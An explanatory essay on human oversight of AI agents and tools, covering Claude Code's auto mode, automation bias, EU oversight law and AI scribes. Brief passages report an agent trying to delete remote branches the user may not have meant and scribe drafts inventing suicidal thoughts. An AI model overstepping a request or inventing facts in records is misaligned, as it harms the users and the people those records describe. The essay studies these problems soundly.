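Adjustable settings let people decide in advance how a system should behave. For example, a resident sets a thermostat to 19 degrees, and the heating keeps the room at that temperature. Settings take little effort to use, but people have to know about them, and whoever chooses the defaults decides for everyone who never opens the settings menu.

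Limits on permissions rule out some actions altogether. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which an AI model checks risky actions so that the user doesn't have to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says the company designed this check never to approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination. Users who want to do that must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Limits inevitably block some legitimate work, and someone has to revise them when the agent takes on new tasks.

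A preview, such as the picture on the phone's screen or a draft email, shows what an action will do, so people can correct a mistake before it does harm. But previews take time to read and help only those who understand them. A programmer may see that a command will delete a folder, while an accountant using the same agent may not.

A person can approve an agent's plan at the start, making one larger decision instead of many small ones. The agent lists the steps it intends to take, and the person accepts, changes or rejects them. This can reveal a misunderstanding before the agent starts work. But plans leave out details, and the agent may run into something unforeseen.

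An override lets a person take over while the system is running. It works only if the person knows about it, notices the problem in time and can still do the job by hand. It can also let people make matters worse, which is why aircraft restrict some of the pilot's controls.

In a handover, the system itself stops and passes the work to a person. For example, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval if its automated check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. An employer that relies on handovers has to keep someone available, which uses up part of the time saved. Without a summary of what has happened so far, that person must start the case again.

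People have less need to check everything in advance when they can undo an agent's actions. They can safely let an agent rearrange a spreadsheet, for example, if they can restore yesterday's version. Undo requires extra storage and engineering, and someone has to notice the mistake before other people act on it. Some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8 per cent of almost a million actions by its customers' agents were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would still take eight irreversible ones.

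A record of actions, like the one kept by an aircraft's flight recorder, helps people find out what went wrong and who was responsible, and can help them repair the damage. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) warns that trading algorithms could destabilise a market before any human can react, but Shneiderman points out that market managers with good logs can often put things right afterwards. Records don't prevent mistakes, however, and organisations have to decide who may see the records and how to protect the privacy of the people they describe.

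### An agent that handles refunds

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refund requests. It would make more sense for the shop to sort the agent's actions by how much harm they could do and how easily it could reverse them than to have an employee approve every one. Claude Code's auto mode works similarly, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. The agent can read files without a check. It can also edit files in the user's project without one, because the user can review those changes later. Most other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, go to an automated check.

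The shop might draw up these rules:

| Action | Who decides | Can the shop reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the order, the customer's message and the returns policy | Agent | Nothing to reverse |
| Add a note to the order | Agent | Yes |
| Refund up to £50 to the original card, within the policy | Agent | Yes, during a one-hour hold |
| Refund more than £50, or make an exception to the policy | Employee, on the agent's proposal | Yes, during a one-hour hold |
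| Email the customer to confirm a completed refund | Agent | No |
| Refund to a different card | Employee only | Often not |

A customer writes that a £35 kettle arrived cracked and attaches a photograph. The agent finds the order, checks the policy, schedules the refund and adds a note. For the next hour, the payment appears on a list where an employee can cancel it. The agent waits until the hour is over to email the customer, because the shop can't take back a message saying that the money is on its way.

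Another customer wants £180 back for a coffee machine that broke after four months. This time the agent prepares a single screen showing the order, the relevant rule, its proposed answer and its reasons. An employee then accepts, changes or rejects the proposal. If the customer disputes the outcome, the agent hands over the whole case with a summary.

The £50 limit determines how much work remains for the staff. If the shop receives 500 refund requests a day, 100 of them for more than £50, and an employee needs two minutes to judge each one properly, reviewing the larger requests takes 200 minutes. Reviewing all 500 would take 1,000 minutes, more than two full-time jobs, and the staff would be tempted to hurry.

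But a limit on each refund does not limit the total. Suppose the agent normally grants 320 of the 400 smaller requests at an average of £25, paying out £8,000 a day. If it misreads the policy and grants the other 80 as well, the shop loses another £2,000 a day without any employee having to approve the refunds. A daily cap of £9,000 would stop the agent before the end of the first day. Smaller errors would stay under the cap, so the shop would also need someone to check a random sample of the refunds.

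### How people supervise agents in practice

Asking people to approve every action seems to work badly as a form of control. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of requests to take a single action. Most of those actions are probably harmless, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, without telling the testers which behaviour they were measuring. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it, whereas Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers also became less careful as they went on, refusing about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

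The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the results to justify making auto mode the default. The company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the two groups may have differed in their users and tasks. Neither result shows that the automated check is better than a careful expert, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

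People seem to examine plans more closely than single actions. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 per cent of its requests to take a single action. This may be partly because a plan contains more to disagree with, and users may reject a plan simply to ask for changes.

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer of its actions and interrupt it more often than new users do. Anthropic's February 2026 study found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among people with 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from 5 to 9 per cent of turns, where a turn is the work Claude does between one user message and the next. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development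 but barely exist anywhere else* gives a less favourable reading, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. These figures don't measure how closely users were watching, and experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

The agent can also stop on its own. Claude Code pauses to ask its user a question more than twice as often when a task is very complex as when it is very simple, and on complex tasks these pauses outnumber users' interruptions. The most common reason is to offer a choice between approaches. This helps people stay in control without watching constantly, but they depend on the agent to recognise when it needs them. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

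### When nobody can follow every step

The main objection to Shneiderman's framework is that control and automation stop being independent when a task is long enough. If an agent takes 600 actions in an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to understand each one, following them all takes five hours. The faster the agent works, the smaller the share of its work a person can check, much as the older scale implied. The phone camera avoids this problem because the user can take in the whole result at a glance.

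Anthropic's February data fit the objection. People appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because the classification sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. The company suggests that involvement likely falls with complexity partly because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Long unsupervised runs were still rare in Claude Code at that time. The median turn took about 45 seconds, although the longest turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

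Laurynas Adomaitis, a researcher at the Swedish research institute RISE, asks what being in control means when people can't inspect every step. A common answer is that they can control the goals, limits and results. The University of Washington's *Designing AI agents that know when to step back* describes a pattern in which people are heavily involved in defining the task and reviewing the results, but less involved while the agent works. They also need a way to step in during that work. RISE describes an interface modelled on strategy games, in which people see their agents laid out in space and use simple commands to group, stop and start them.

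Programmers already divide decisions in roughly this way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using an AI model to identify the important decisions and who made them. People made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Each user message set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

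The evidence suggests that people who direct an agent by setting its goals still need to understand the work. Each message from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. When a session ran into trouble, experts still reached a verified success 15 per cent of the time and novices 4 per cent. These figures are correlations based on a model's reading of the transcripts.

When people stop controlling the steps of a task, they lose some control over the result, because how a task is done can change what it achieves. Anthropic's engineers describe a user who asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on a program. The agent tried to delete branches on a remote server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The refund agent makes similar choices whenever it decides what counts as "damaged". Over thousands of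 cases, those choices become the shop's policy, even if no manager agreed to them.

Results are also easier to check in some occupations than in others. Programmers can run their code and see whether it works, but Anthropic notes that checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. A social worker can easily tell whether a scribe's note reads well, but has to remember the visit to notice that the note omits a child's remark. People who no longer do the steps themselves may lose the skill to judge the result or take over, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued about industrial automation in 1983.

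Finally, some control passes to the company that supplies the agent. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, including for work other than programming. Users can still choose another mode, and administrators can add their own rules. If nobody does either, Anthropic's settings determine which actions a person sees before the agent takes them.

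## When human oversight exists only in name

An employer can appoint someone to approve a machine's decisions and still get almost no oversight. A reviewer has real control only with:

- time to examine each case properly;
- information about the case and about how the system reached its answer;
- the competence to judge the case without the system;
- authority to overrule the system;
- no penalty for using that authority.

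The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024, which covers companies that manage people through apps, requires most of the items on this list. Companies must employ enough people to oversee automated decisions, and ensure they have the competence, training and authority to override those decisions. The directive also protects these people from dismissal or discipline for using that authority.

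*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research on promotions that reduce the hours a patent examiner gets for each application. After being promoted, examiners search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. The cause is presumably the reduced time rather than a loss of competence.

For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers about the AI systems they use, and several lacked one of the other conditions. A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, and said the software approved one and refused the other. Without knowing the reason, the loan officer couldn't explain the refusal or tell whether it was a mistake. A doctor found the AI tools too opaque to learn from during training, and learned to use them only after developing independent judgement in other ways. A reviewer who never develops that judgement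 can check only whether an answer looks plausible.

Two bank managers told Lee and colleagues about customers who had gone bankrupt after a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. They thought the software had misjudged some of these people, but they had little ability to record an exception or change the result. A recruiting director did have the authority to reject the AI's recommendation, but had to explain the decision only when disagreeing with it: "If you disagree, you have to explain yourself to the team."

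### Two errors in 200 cases

Suppose a reviewer has to approve 200 decisions in an eight-hour day. Without any breaks, that leaves 2.4 minutes for each. If the system gets 1 per cent of its decisions wrong, the reviewer must find two errors among 198 sound decisions.

*Flow-by-Flow* expresses the limit on proper review as

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*,

where *V* is the number of decisions, *L* the time a proper review takes and *C* the reviewers' total time. If a proper review takes six minutes, 200 decisions require 1,200 minutes, or two and a half reviewers. A single reviewer can either examine 80 cases properly and wave through the other 120, or hurry through them all.

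Giving reviewers more time would not solve the whole problem. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it is right 99 per cent of the time. Even a careful reviewer approves almost everything, and so has little reason to expect the next check to matter. Reviewers are also rarely corrected when they miss an error, because the employer learns about it only if somebody complains.

Suspicion also causes problems. A wary reviewer who wrongly objects to 5 per cent of the sound cases would raise about ten false alarms a day and catch at most two real errors. Roughly five in six objections would be mistaken, and the colleagues who handle the objections might soon stop taking them seriously.

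A visible mistake can make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people worked with an AI agent that sometimes left a hidden defect in its work. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These are small numbers, but the reviewer with 200 cases would go through about 100 correct ones between one error and the next. In Anthropic's much larger experiment with programmers, testers similarly refused fewer dangerous commands the longer a session went on.

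### Automation bias

So far the reviewer has had too little time and too little reason to look. Automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily, makes the problem worse. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that this bias produces errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem the machine didn't flag. The reviewer's two daily errors could be of either kind.

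Researchers can distinguish automation bias from ordinary mistakes by asking people for their own answer first and then seeing whether wrong advice changes it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, describes this measure. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a similar design to compare people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. They switched to a wrong recommendation at a rate of 3.9 per cent in one sample and 9.0 per cent in the other.

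Those rates may understate the problem in offices, where most reviewers see the machine's answer first, because committing to an answer before seeing the machine's is known to reduce over-reliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a favourable opinion of AI. Office software often makes rejecting an answer more work than approving it, by letting reviewers approve with one click but requiring a written reason for a rejection.

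A better interface doesn't necessarily make human oversight more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of people checking an AI agent's work. Participants who read a long display of the agent's steps missed small but important errors. The researchers then designed an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* also often felt sure of their work after missing a defect, and seeing the previous round's results did not reduce their confidence.

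These results may not apply to skilled professionals. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Those four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their own work. Many of the others relied on online crowd workers, who had no stake in the answer and earned more by hurrying. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, also complain that most empirical research on oversight uses artificial checking tasks. An expert reviewer will probably do better than a crowd worker if the employer allows enough time, but a quota of 200 cases a day gives the expert a reason to hurry too.

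### The ironies of automation

Automation can reduce operators' competence, as Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial control rooms and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. The operator must then monitor the machine and take over when it fails.

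People are bad at monitoring machines. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Taking over from the machine is also difficult because skills fade without use. An experienced operator who has spent years watching may have lost their proficiency. Yet machines tend to fail in unusual conditions, when the operator needs more skill than usual.

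The problem can take a generation to appear. Bainbridge noted that operators at the time had learned their skills by running plants manually, but their successors would not have done so. A council whose AI scribe suggests a risk level for each child might see no loss of judgement at first, because its social workers learned to assess families without AI. Ten years later, many of the people checking the suggestions might never have made an assessment unaided. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

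*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes how an AI model told to look for one thing may leave out a hazard that it would otherwise have reported. The person relying on the model will then find it hard to notice the omission.

### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

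In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever Uber's own software was driving. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had been looking at a phone and bore some of the blame. But the job was to watch a car that nearly always drove itself, and Bainbridge thought people could not sustain that kind of watching.

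Lee and colleagues found less dramatic cases in ordinary workplaces. They distinguish three roles for AI by asking who decides and who has to answer for the decision:

| Role of the AI | Who decides | What the worker answers for | What workers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, as in healthcare | The worker | Their own decision | Warnings about when the system may be unreliable, brief for experts and fuller for trainees |
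| Arbiter, as in lending | The software | The software's decision, to the customer | Reasons they could pass on, and a way to correct cases the software misjudged |
| Manager, as in scheduling and hiring | The software, by default | Any departure from its instructions | Ways to challenge patterns in its decisions, and people to discuss them with |

The bank employees were the most exposed. One said of customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Lee and colleagues call this "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that workers still answer for decisions that the AI now partly or wholly makes. The customer needs to know what to change before applying again, so an explanation written for the employee does not solve the problem.

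Where AI acted as a manager, workers could learn little from a single decision. One worker at a multinational chain wondered why the same colleague was always at the bar, and whether the scheduling software was rewarding speed. Any one of those shifts would have looked normal to a reviewer. The study is small, and because each role came mainly from one industry, the effect of the role can't be separated from that of the industry. The study also included no interviews with customers or system designers.

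Another worker at a chain said that somebody now came in once a week to check whether staff were following the system. So a person was overseeing other people to enforce the software's instructions. The writer Cory Doctorow calls a worker in this kind of position a "reverse centaur". In this usage, a centaur is a person assisted by a machine, like a human head on a horse's strong body. In a reverse centaur, the machine is the head, and the person works at its pace and makes up for what it can't do. Licklider had noticed much the same arrangement in 1960 in automated systems whose operators were there mainly to help the machine.

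Doctorow describes a hypothetical hospital that dismisses most of its radiologists and has the rest check an AI system's diagnoses at high speed. The remaining radiologists must stay vigilant although the system is usually right, and they take the blame when it misses a tumour. This is another instance of the 200-case problem. Reviewing a machine's work does not by itself make someone a reverse centaur. A radiologist who sets the pace, and can refuse to sign off a scan without more time, is still using the system as a tool.

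### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and argued that they have two flaws. First, people mostly cannot do what the policies require, partly because of automation bias. Second, the policies legitimise algorithms that governments might otherwise have to reject. An agency can answer doubts about a faulty or controversial system by promising that a person will check every decision. If the system then does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

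Green would put the burden on the agency instead. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using it for the decision and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Human review sometimes works, however. Green acknowledges that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's mistaken risk scores. The staff also had the details of the report about the child, so they could judge the risk independently of the score.

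A study of American courts suggests how design can help. When someone is sued over a debt and does not respond, the court can rule for the creditor by default, but a reviewer should still check that the creditor's documents meet the legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared people doing this check with and without an AI assistant that cited evidence (n = 204). Those with the assistant were more accurate and, depending on the requirement, 24 to 34 per cent faster.

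The study is only a partial reply to Green, because its reviewers used an AI system to help check creditors' documents, whereas Green is concerned with people who check an algorithm's decisions. But a citation is useful in both situations because a person can look it up. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that an AI system's explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking its answer easier than doing the task alone, and can increase it when they don't.

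Green's demand for evidence is compatible with these successes. The employer with 200 daily decisions could slip in cases it knows to be wrong and count how many the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches one in ten, the employer cannot honestly call the review a safeguard.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including many of those used in hiring, managing staff and judging whether someone should get a loan. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

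- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

For some systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 26 also requires deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

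These rules cover the conditions for real control less completely than the Platform Work Directive does:

| Condition | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Platform Work Directive, Article 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | "Necessary support", with no mention of time | Enough staff for effective oversight |
| Information | Yes | Not specified for overseers |
| Competence | Yes | Yes |
| Authority to overrule | Yes | Yes |
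| No penalty | Not mentioned | Protection from dismissal and discipline |

A provider could therefore supply clear instructions, a warning about automation bias and a working stop button to an employer that allows 2.4 minutes per case. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers neglects how design and context cause the bias. Regulators will also struggle to tell whether oversight is "effective", a requirement that traditional compliance tests cannot easily address, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025).

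As of December 2026, Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. They were due to take effect for most high-risk uses in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulined products such as medical devices. Systems in use before those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must bring theirs into line by August 2030. A separate duty concerning staff's AI literacy already applies, but the same regulation weakened it. Employers must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, rather than ensure a sufficient level of it.

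Since 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation has given people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. An employer might try to avoid this rule by adding a reviewer who approves everything, but the EU's data protection authorities say in their guidance that a token gesture does not count as human involvement.

The Platform Work Directive could help many of the people whose work is already directed by software. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Under the directive, only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. But the directive depends on national laws, which member states had to adopt by 2 December 2026. All but four missed the deadline, as Stawiska (2026) reported the next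 day in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*.

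## Whether time saved by AI goes to human contact

Careful oversight takes time, and saving time is a main reason why hospitals and councils buy AI scribes. Many also promise that staff will spend the saved time with patients and families. That promise depends on five premises:

1. The tool saves time.
2. Checking its output does not use the time up.
3. The employer leaves the time with the worker.
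4. The worker spends it on people.
5. Those people are better off.

The extra contact that people receive is

(time saved − time spent checking) × (share the employer leaves) × (share spent on people).

Suppose an AI scribe saves a social worker four hours of typing a week, but checking its drafts takes one hour. The council fills half of the remaining three hours with new cases, and the social worker spends half of what is left with families already on the caseload. Those families gain 45 minutes between them, less than a fifth of the original saving, and may or may not benefit from it.

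AI scribes make a good test case because they have spread unusually fast. Hospital record systems also log how long clinicians spend on notes, so researchers don't have to rely on people's impressions.

### How much time scribes save

In the main medical studies, AI saved doctors between nothing and a little over 20 minutes a day. The lowest figure comes from *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Researchers randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors from 14 specialties to one of two AI scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to a control group that wrote notes as usual. Over two months, doctors with Nabla cut their time on notes by 9.5 per cent compared with the control group, while doctors with DAX Copilot showed no significant change. Doctors in both scribe groups used the tools in only about three visits in ten,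 which may have reduced the savings.

Afshar and colleagues found a larger effect among 66 practitioners in two American states. In their 24-week stepped-wedge trial, all the practitioners eventually got the scribe, in random order, and those still waiting served as the comparison. With the scribe, practitioners spent about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) less a day on notes, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. They also worked half an hour less a day outside working hours, but that result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed the highest 3 per cent of daily observations.

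A much larger study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in April 2026. It followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems, 1,809 of whom adopted an AI scribe, and compared changes in adopters' working time with changes among colleagues without one. For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, adopters spent 16 fewer minutes (10 per cent) writing notes and 13.4 fewer minutes (3 per cent) in the record system overall. They also handled 0.49 more visits a week. Their record work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly.

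The study was not randomised. Clinicians at four of the five sites chose whether to adopt a scribe, so adopters may have differed from their colleagues in ways the analysis didn't adjust for. The estimates are most reliable for the first five months, and clinicians may get better at using the tool after that. Those who used it in at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes on notes, but only about a third of adopters used it that much.

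People's own estimates of the time they save tend to be higher than measured savings. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a pilot at one medical group, most participants reported saving hours a week outside the clinic. Data from the record system showed that heavy users saved an average of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or just over an hour in a five-day week. The two figures cover slightly different people and times of day, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about surveys, which supply most of the evidence outside medicine.

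### Relief without much extra time

Doctors in both trials felt less worn out, even when they saved little time. Afshar's practitioners scored 0.44 points lower on a five-point scale of exhaustion and disengagement when they had the scribe. At UCLA, doctors with either product reported better scores for burnout and workload than the control group. DAX Copilot saved no measurable time, but its users' scores improved at least as much as those of Nabla users.

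Rebecca Mishuris, the *JAMA* study's senior author, similarly concludes in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the minutes saved are unlikely to explain all of the fall in burnout that earlier studies found. Her own study did not measure burnout. One possible explanation for the rest of the fall is that correcting a draft is less tiring than listening and typing at once.

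The relief itself is uncertain. Doctors in the UCLA trial knew whether they had a scribe, which could have affected the results, and its researchers want larger trials to confirm the burnout findings. The pilot at the medical group found no significant change in burnout. The pooled results in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 meta-analysis, are compatible with no improvement in a new setting.

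### What checking costs

The time an AI scribe saves depends on how carefully someone reads its drafts. Suppose it spares a social worker 30 minutes of typing on each of eight visits a week, or four hours in all. Skimming the drafts at three minutes each would take 24 minutes of that time. Checking them line by line at 25 minutes each would take three hours and 20 minutes, and save only 40 minutes overall.

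Social workers vary widely in how long they spend checking what AI scribes write. In 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of AI on society, conducted 39 interviews across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, mostly with social workers who used scribes. Some spent a few minutes checking a document and others spent hours, writes the institute's associate director, Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?* Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, said in CELCIS's webinar on children's care, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, that some social workers checked so thoroughly that they saved no time. Others, he said, looked for glaring errors for two minutes and pasted the text into the council's system.

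The drafts needed checking. One described suicidal thoughts that nobody had mentioned in the conversation, and the social worker removed this before filing the record. Other drafts contained the wrong names, or mentioned the weather or the pets when the important point was that the parents' arguments were distressing their child. None of the interviewees said such errors had got into their own records, but some had seen apparent AI errors in their colleagues' work.

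Some faults are hard to see even in a careful check. The London School of Economics's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025) reports that Google's AI model Gemma played down women's health problems compared with men's when it summarised care notes. A social worker reading one woman's note could miss this because there is no matching note about a man to compare it with.

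The easiest way to keep the time saved is therefore to review less thoroughly, and overloaded social workers already have reason to do so. CASCAIDr (2026), a legal advice organisation for social care, concludes from the institute's report that human review "is work" and takes up scarce capacity. Parker wants councils to set aside part of the saved time for review.

The medical evidence is more reassuring about time. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, Tan, Mohammad Rafi and colleagues (2026) had observers sit in on 169 consultations at Singapore General Hospital and time the work. Documentation took 4.5 minutes per consultation with the scribe, including the time clinicians spent reviewing, editing and copying the draft, compared with 5.3 minutes without it. The researchers did not assess whether the notes were accurate. In an Australian trial, *Performance,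 acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, clinicians accepted 58 per cent of drafts unchanged. That could mean that the drafts were good or that clinicians barely read them, and the trial did find some invented or incorrect content.

The time an AI scribe saves also depends on what it replaces. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a pilot in one emergency department that already employed human scribes. For adult patients, doctors spent 4.3 minutes in the notes with the AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one. Employers that can afford human scribes can also use them to reduce doctors' typing.

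### Thirty-nine minutes a week

Consider a clinician with 32 scheduled patient hours a week. At the average rate that Rotenstein and colleagues found, a scribe saves

4 × 13.4 ≈ 54 minutes a week.

If a visit lasts 30 minutes, the extra 0.49 of a visit takes about 15 minutes, which leaves 39 minutes. This estimate is rough because extra visits also produce extra notes.

The 39 minutes are time outside the record system, and nobody measured how the clinician used them. The clinician may have talked to patients for longer, eaten lunch or gone home. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have used some of the time saved on notes to answer patients' messages, deal with test results or review records. Because that work is mostly done in the record system, it could explain why note-writing time fell by more than total record time, a difference of about ten minutes a week for this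 clinician.

The extra half visit came even though none of the five health systems made clinicians book more patients in return for a scribe. It brought in an estimated $167 per clinician a month. A hospital that has to justify the cost of the software may want more income than that.

In a commentary published with the study, researchers at the American health organisation Kaiser Permanente warned that health systems "risk squandering the benefits of time savings" if they rely on more visits to pay for AI scribes (quoted in The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*). The researchers suggested also counting other financial returns, such as lower staff turnover and fewer costly errors, and judging scribes by patients' experience and health.

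"Squandering" may be too strong a word where patients are waiting, because an extra visit also gives human contact to somebody who would otherwise have waited longer. But this differs from the benefit hospitals advertise when they promise each patient more of the doctor's time.

Employers sometimes promise that AI will both give staff more time with people and let them serve more people. GOSH (2025), the Great Ormond Street children's hospital in London, led a trial of an AI scribe called TORTUS at nine National Health Service sites, and announced that it freed clinicians to spend nearly a quarter more time with patients. It also reported that emergency staff saw 13.4 per cent more patients per shift. It valued the extra emergency capacity at £658 million a year if the scribe went nationwide, assuming that each clinician would use the saved time to see one more patient per shift.

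### Who gets the time in social work

Social workers spend only about a fifth of their week face to face with the people they serve, according to Parker. That is a little over seven hours in a 37-hour week. If employers kept the promise that time saved by AI would go to human contact, four more hours would increase that contact by more than half.

Most of the social workers in the Ada Lovelace Institute's study said they benefited directly from the time AI saved and could decide how to use it. One team leader thought this might change if managers set targets for larger caseloads or quicker appointments. CASCAIDr's summary of the report also describes less obvious ways to lose the time, such as managers' demands and expectations of longer, more detailed records.

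Stephen Morgan, who directs social work services for Dumfries and Galloway in Scotland, told the CELCIS webinar that some other areas saw the freed time as a chance to give social workers more cases. He ruled out using the scribe to save money because his staff were already too busy. Before introducing it, the council found that its frontline children and families staff worked an average of nine unpaid hours a week. In a pilot with a different team, which protects vulnerable adults, staff saved up to nine hours a week on average. If the children's staff saved as much, all of that time could go towards ending their unpaid overtime, leaving no extra time with families.

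That would still be a good outcome for the staff, and perhaps for families too if fewer experienced social workers resigned. Some of the institute's interviewees said they effectively had a nine-to-five job for the first time in years and spent more time with their own families. One used the time for more contact with the children they worked with than the law required, such as messaging them and asking how their day at school had gone.

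Morgan's council planned to repeat its study of working time after 12 months of full use. The repeat study would test the promise more directly than a count of hours saved, because it would show whether staff spent more time with children and families. To make the same comparison, other councils would need to measure working time before they introduced a scribe.

### Where the time goes in other jobs

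Surveys of the wider workforce suggest that AI saves its users an hour or more a week. The largest study with detail on what workers do with that time is *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025). It surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark, in 11 occupations that AI chatbots were likely to affect. Users reported saving an average of 2.8 per cent of their working time, according to TechRadar's *Generative AI isn't biting into wages, replacing workers, and isn't saving time*. That is about an hour in a 37-hour week.

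Fortune (2025) reported that workers put more than 80 per cent of the saved time into other work tasks and less than 10 per cent into breaks or leisure. The other tasks included new ones that AI had created, such as editing its output or redesigning exams to stop students cheating with it. Humlum told Fortune that what matters is whether the time goes to a productive task. To tell whether it goes to human contact, one would also have to know whether the task involved another person, since "other work tasks" could mean a home visit or work on a spreadsheet.

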